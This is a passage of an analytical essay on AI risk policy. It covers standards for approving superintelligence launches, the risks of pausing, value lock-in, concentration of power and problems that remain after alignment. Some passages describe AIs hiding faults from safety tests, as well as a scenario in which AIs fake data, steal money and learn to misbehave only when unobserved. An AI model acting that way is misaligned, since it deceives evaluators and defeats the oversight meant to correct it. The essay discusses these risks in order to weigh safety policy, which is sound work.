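Karnofsky, like Dai, warns that developers will tend to judge these risks in their own favour. If the developer's risk today were really 20%, and a year's work would still reduce it to 4%, launching now would be worse than waiting in every row of the table.

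Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* offers a plan for a developer that aims only to minimise extreme risks. Real companies also want money and influence, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to them alone.

### Four standards for a green light

A green light is a decision, under an agreed standard, that developers may proceed to the next level of capability. Approving one system for launch is a smaller decision than lifting the limits on everyone, because lifting them also requires confidence that nobody else will build an unaligned system. Any standard for either decision can approve something unsafe or block something safe.

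| Standard | It could approve a dangerous system if | It could block a safe system if |
|---|---|---|
| Near-proof | The proof rests on a false assumption | Nobody can prove anything about so complex a system |
| Scientific consensus | The experts share a blind spot | The experts never agree |
| Safety case | The system hides its faults from the tests | Reviewers always want more evidence |
| Lower risk than further delay | Developers exaggerate the danger of waiting | Developers underestimate that danger |

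In 2017, MIRI asked developers for something close to proof that a system was safe. They would have to state and check every basic assumption behind their belief in its safety, and explain what problem each part of the system was working on. This standard is the best protection against hidden faults, but nobody could meet it for today's largest networks. Even a valid proof covers only what it describes. An attack called Rowhammer, for instance, changes data in computer memory by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips, so a proof about the software alone couldn't rule it out.

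The Statement on Superintelligence calls for broad scientific agreement and public support. This would stop one optimistic company from deciding for everybody. But MIRI warns that both regulators and experts may find it hard to tell when it is safe to continue. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that the evidence will be fairly ambiguous by default, which would force people either to gamble on a launch or to block it. Requiring a consensus would then mean blocking it, possibly for decades.

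A safety case can succeed without proof, but it has to rely on evidence that the AI may be able to influence. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* compares this to testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. In its story, developers catch AIs faking data and stealing money, and retrain them each time. Incidents become rarer with every generation, until a manager predicts that a large enough model will never cause one. This decline would look like strong evidence in a safety case, but the training may have taught the AIs to misbehave only when nobody would find out.

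An obviously unaligned AI would probably fail any reasonable review. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* therefore identifies partial success as the bigger concern, where developers align AIs well enough to deploy them but discover the harmful exceptions too late. A safety case would be stronger if developers had to predict where the system would fail and outsiders then tested those predictions.

Only the last standard, lower risk than further delay, takes the risk of waiting into account. But under it, the risk everyone else may accept rises with the risk taken by the most reckless rival. In the bottom row of the table of launch risks, if the rival's risk rose from 50% to 90%, the total risk of waiting would be about 30%. By this standard, a developer whose AI could stop the rival could then justify a launch that was 29% likely to end in catastrophe.

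It would be safer to leave this comparison to a body that doesn't profit from the launch, can check the claims about the rival, and must try to stop the rival first. Governments could also set a limit on risk, such as 1%, that applies to every developer whatever its rivals do. This limit would sometimes forbid the less dangerous choice, but it would also prevent developers from using one another's recklessness as an excuse, which I expect would matter more often.

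### Narrow tools and smarter people

People may be able to get much of what they want without superintelligence. Aguirre describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and proposes building "Tool AI" that never has all three. For example, a program that predicts protein shapes can be superhuman but narrow, and a general assistant can wait for a person to approve each step. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.

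Aguirre doesn't think alignment alone would make superintelligence safe to build. Even an obedient system could concentrate power in a few hands, make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, or provoke a war with countries that feared being left behind. He would allow more powerful systems only after people had the science and institutions to manage them, and he wants humanity as a whole to make that decision.

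Tool AI would make a halt much easier to bear, but it can't replace the halt because it doesn't stop others from building superintelligence. The boundary would also be hard to enforce. Customers want AI that works without supervision, today's agents are already fairly general and autonomous, and somebody could connect several permitted tools into a system with all three properties.

Yudkowsky and Soares would rather make people smarter first and leave alignment to them. One way to do this might be whole-brain emulation, copying a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The aim is still to build superintelligence, though it would take longer, because MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never did.

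Soares also thinks human enhancement or emulation would avoid the difficulty of setting a standard for AI, because success is easier to recognise. Regulators could, for instance, check an emulation's memories and judgement against those of the person it came from. Both approaches still carry some risk. An emulation might run much faster than a human brain and make copies of itself, and enhancement might make people cleverer without making them kinder. Emulation research might also teach developers how to build brain-like AI before anyone had copied a person.

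Time is the greater problem. If enhancement began with embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about 25 years to grow up and train. If America and China each had a 5% chance per year of abandoning a halt, the chance that neither would have left by then is about 8%. Methods that worked on adults could be much faster, but nobody yet knows how to make an adult dramatically more intelligent.

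## How does the order shape the long-term future?

Unaligned and aligned superintelligence might be built only months apart, but whichever comes first could shape the world for as long as civilisation exists. An unaligned superintelligence that took control would probably keep it. An aligned one could also make its owners' wishes permanent, including bad ones.

### How could anything last that long?

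Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that people could fix the distant future, even though most governments and creeds change beyond recognition within a few centuries. In it, the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but still leaves the ball in one slot. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely. Some things can still change afterwards. For example, American dominance could become permanent while American government kept changing.

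MacAskill imagines a dominant power that wants to keep its constitution forever. The power trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds every military and police robot to obey that AGI. It also stores copies of the original AGI in several places. As the working AGIs learn and change, a stored copy is used to check that they still have the same goals, as if judges could ask James Madison what he had meant.

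The same technology could remove much of what has brought regimes down. A digital copy of a dictator like Stalin wouldn't have to die, and further copies could run the army. Designers could choose what new AIs believe, avoiding the change that often comes when children reject their parents' beliefs. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and eventually there might be no new inventions to upset it.

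A regime wouldn't need all this at the start. It could use ten secure years to secure the next twenty, and those to secure the next forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". But to last forever, it would also have to become safer at each stage. With a 10% chance of falling in each stage, it would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and almost no chance of lasting forever. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance that it never falls is about 81%.

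Nobody has built such an institution, and the idea depends on AIs whose goals stay fixed for thousands of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also uncertain. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ), mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

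### Is a mistake more permanent than a delay?

If a launch goes badly wrong, there may be nobody left to correct it, while people who wait too long can still launch later unless the delay becomes permanent. This asymmetry is why Bostrom's 2003 calculation favoured enormous delays.

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, makes this case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He gives a 10–50% chance that the law will delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was meant to last three months, became part of a plan to close every plant. A pause on AI could grow in the same way if ending it required proof that a system was safe, because an AI might be hiding its intentions.

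Even so, a pause without an end date may end. It would become permanent if another catastrophe destroyed civilisation, if society stagnated until it could no longer resume development, or if the regime enforcing the pause entrenched itself. Suppose launching today has an 80% chance of a good outcome and a 20% chance of permanent disaster, and ten years of research would halve the risk of disaster. The table shows the chance of a good outcome after waiting.

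| Yearly chance that the delay becomes permanent | Chance of a good outcome after ten years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 1% | 81% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 54% |

Waiting is better as long as the yearly chance is below about 1.2%. This chance works like the background hazard in the waiting-time models, but it also includes political dangers that the pause creates. Carlsmith's figure for other catastrophes, 0.1% a year, is well below that threshold. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely stagnation or an entrenched regime is.

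Carlsmith thinks deciding never to build superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but also that restraint will be too imperfect for people to have that option. Matthew Barnett agrees that pauses are hard to enforce everywhere. Countries still can't get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke an AI pause might gain far more than a tax haven does. He concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

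A moderate pause would therefore probably fail before it became permanent, and it could end in a reckless launch. A pause strict enough to last forever would need a regime that might itself be a permanent disaster. The asymmetry is a much stronger reason to wait several years than to wait indefinitely.

The asymmetry also assumes that the mistake is permanent. Even human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation here, and puts the chance that aliens would settle the region if none did at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, there would be only a 25% chance that nobody took our place. An unaligned superintelligence would probably build a civilisation too, so the distant future gives us a reason to care about the order only if we think that civilisation would be worse than ours.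 Most people probably think it would, and the deaths of everyone alive would be a terrible loss in any case.

### Could restraint do lasting harm?

Whoever enforces a halt might abuse that power. The problem is smaller within one country, because a regulator can approve a technology without owning it. America's Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies planes but doesn't build them. Carlsmith would like AI companies to compete under a similar system, keeping their methods secret from one another while a neutral agency reviews their safety cases.

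Between America and China, however, no inspector would be neutral. A good safety case may reveal how a system works, and each government would expect the other's inspectors to pass the details to their own government. The two countries could avoid this by merging their projects, or one could impose its rules on the other. Either way, the people who decided what anyone may build would also control the most powerful AI.

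Governments could divide the work among several bodies, require them to operate openly, and make their powers expire unless members renewed them. These safeguards would work only if members were willing to enforce them. But a race also concentrates power, because even a small lead could become decisive if AI began improving itself quickly. A council that can only forbid training runs is dangerous, but probably less dangerous than a government that owns the only superintelligence.

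*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the AI teaching group fast.ai, takes the opposite view. It warns that safety rules could leave the best models to those rich enough to train them or ruthless enough to steal them, and recommends open-source development instead. But openness spreads dangerous abilities along with power. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with making pandemic agents.

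Cautious democracies could also fall behind authoritarian states, which might use AI to make their rule permanent. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. An agreement could in principle hold every country at its current level of AI capability, and a democracy with a lead can slow down without losing all of it. Neither removes the trade-off. How far a democracy should be willing to fall behind depends on how likely the next system is to be unaligned, since a democracy that builds an unaligned system loses everything too.

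Finally, if chips and algorithms improve during a pause on training large models, developers build up an overhang, meaning unused capacity that makes a sudden jump possible when the pause ends. If available computing power doubled and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could use 6³ = 216 times as much effective computing power after three years. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, one participant warned that progress might partly catch up with its old trend after a pause. Powerful AI would still arrive later, but people would have less time during the most dangerous stage. Fear of the jump might also stop governments from ending the pause.

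Governments could reduce the overhang by limiting chip production, and they could lift limits gradually. *We're not ready* proposes resuming in small steps, each of which might lead to another pause. For example, developers could work through a 216-fold overhang in four steps if each step let them use up to four times as much effective computing power as the last. Each step would still have to be enforced, so the institutions enforcing the pause would have to outlast it.

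### Whose intentions would it serve?

An aligned superintelligence might serve one person, a company, a government or all of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares want to put off deciding which. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the supplement to their book, they warn that treating a superintelligence as a prize encourages a race. People can agree on a ban without agreeing on what they would do with an aligned system.

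Their tentative answer is "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's old proposal that the machine do what people would want if they knew more. They would count the wishes of every living human, mainly because rivals are more likely to accept this than any narrower group.

But some decisions can't wait until the system exists. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of agreements to share power, which are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Countries that don't know who will build superintelligence first all have a reason to agree to share power in case they lose, but the winner would have much less reason to do so.

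One reader of Michael Dickens's essay *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argued that full alignment would leave only political problems. A superintelligence that shared your values would care about whatever you cared about, so the task would be to make sure the right people were present when it was first switched on. Dickens answered that power-hungry people would win that struggle. They would also be harder to remove than today's dictators, who depend on soldiers and officials that can refuse orders. Even a well-meaning ruler might never have to listen to opposing arguments, and so might never discover a moral mistake.

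### Is the power itself the danger?

Nielsen thinks the larger danger of superintelligence is the power it gives to whoever or whatever uses it, and that people who ask mainly whether it will escape control are missing this. Deep knowledge of nature can do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for instance, helped produce both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Bostrom calls the possibility that such recipes exist the vulnerable world hypothesis.

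An AI that obeys its users could be as deadly as one that disobeys them if those users want to cause mass death. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse. By one historian's account, police found enough of its nerve gas, sarin, to kill more than four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. An obedient superintelligence could have given the cult the skill it lacked. Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but others can remove that training or build a system without it.

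Nielsen concludes that alignment is only a subsidiary goal, as strong arms are for a swimmer who wants to reach the Olympics. He suspects that much alignment work has made disaster more likely. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, which helped start the current AI race. He says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Nielsen also raises a good objection. If people in 5000 BCE had been told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they might have expected only ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law and democracy. He replies that we can't count on institutions to improve fast enough, and that a recipe for ruin might have no equally cheap defence.

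His argument is most convincing if many people have unrestricted access to superintelligence. Restricting access to a few people would make such a recipe easier to contain, but would give those people enormous power. The order still matters, because an unaligned superintelligence would have the same dangerous knowledge and people would have no reliable way to govern it. But reaching aligned superintelligence first isn't enough for a good future.

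### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also hand over their influence gradually. They already delegate serious decisions to machines. Trading algorithms contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch its nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were dead. Nielsen doubts that people could simply switch off a harmful AI that the economy depended on, just as they would struggle to switch off Facebook.

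Competition would push people to delegate more decisions to AIs. A company that waited for human managers to approve each decision might lose to one that didn't, and armies might face the same pressure. Governments also need their citizens' work and taxes, which gives citizens some power over them. If AIs did nearly all the work, governments would have less reason to listen to their citizens.

Every AI in this scenario could be doing exactly what its owner asked. The owners might even foresee the outcome, but any owner that stopped delegating would fall behind the others. They would need common rules about which decisions people must keep making themselves, and these would be easier to adopt before the owners depended on the AIs.

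### Solve the rest first, or reflect later?

*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists problems that could ruin the future even if alignment succeeded, including moral error and the mistreatment of animals or of AIs that turn out to be conscious. Dickens doubts that researchers could solve them all within a decade. If there were eight problems, each with an independent 80% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all eight would be 17%. A pause would give people more time to work on all of them, and it might matter more for these problems than for alignment, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment.

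The alternative is to build aligned superintelligence first and then hold a "long reflection", a period in which humanity puts off irreversible decisions while it works out what it values. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for holding one before humanity builds AGI, and MacAskill once suggested the reflection might last a million years. People might need much less time with a superintelligence to help.

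Dickens thinks this plan faces a dilemma. If the superintelligence has fixed values, people must settle the moral questions before they build it. If it is corrigible, meaning it lets its controllers change its goals, whoever controls it could seize power and end the reflection. A design in between might avoid both problems, for example by protecting the reflection while leaving most other questions open. Dickens accepts that such a design may be possible but thinks a solution is a long way off.

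A reader replied to Dickens that if humans can solve these problems, AIs as capable as humans should be able to solve them too. Dickens worries that developers can't easily train an AI to do good philosophy, because nobody knows how to grade the answers. People may also ignore a correct answer. For example, most moral philosophers think factory farming is wrong, but it continues.

The same difficulty counts against a pause. Dickens admits that extra time might not help, because most people don't care much about the welfare of wild animals or AIs. He also admits that an aligned superintelligence might do better than people would. He considers a compromise in which developers build AI at about the human level, stop there and use its help. This resembles Carlsmith's plan for the sweet spot, and the compromise fails if developers can't stop before AI starts rapidly improving itself.

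People don't have to settle all these questions at once. They need to decide who will control a superintelligence, and how others can correct its controllers, before anyone builds it, because whoever controls it may refuse to negotiate afterwards. They also can't put off deciding how to treat possibly conscious AIs until some distant period of reflection if companies are creating huge numbers of them in the meantime. Dividing up other star systems can wait, as long as nobody claims them first. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying large-scale space settlement, because settlement could turn one country's temporary lead into permanent superiority.
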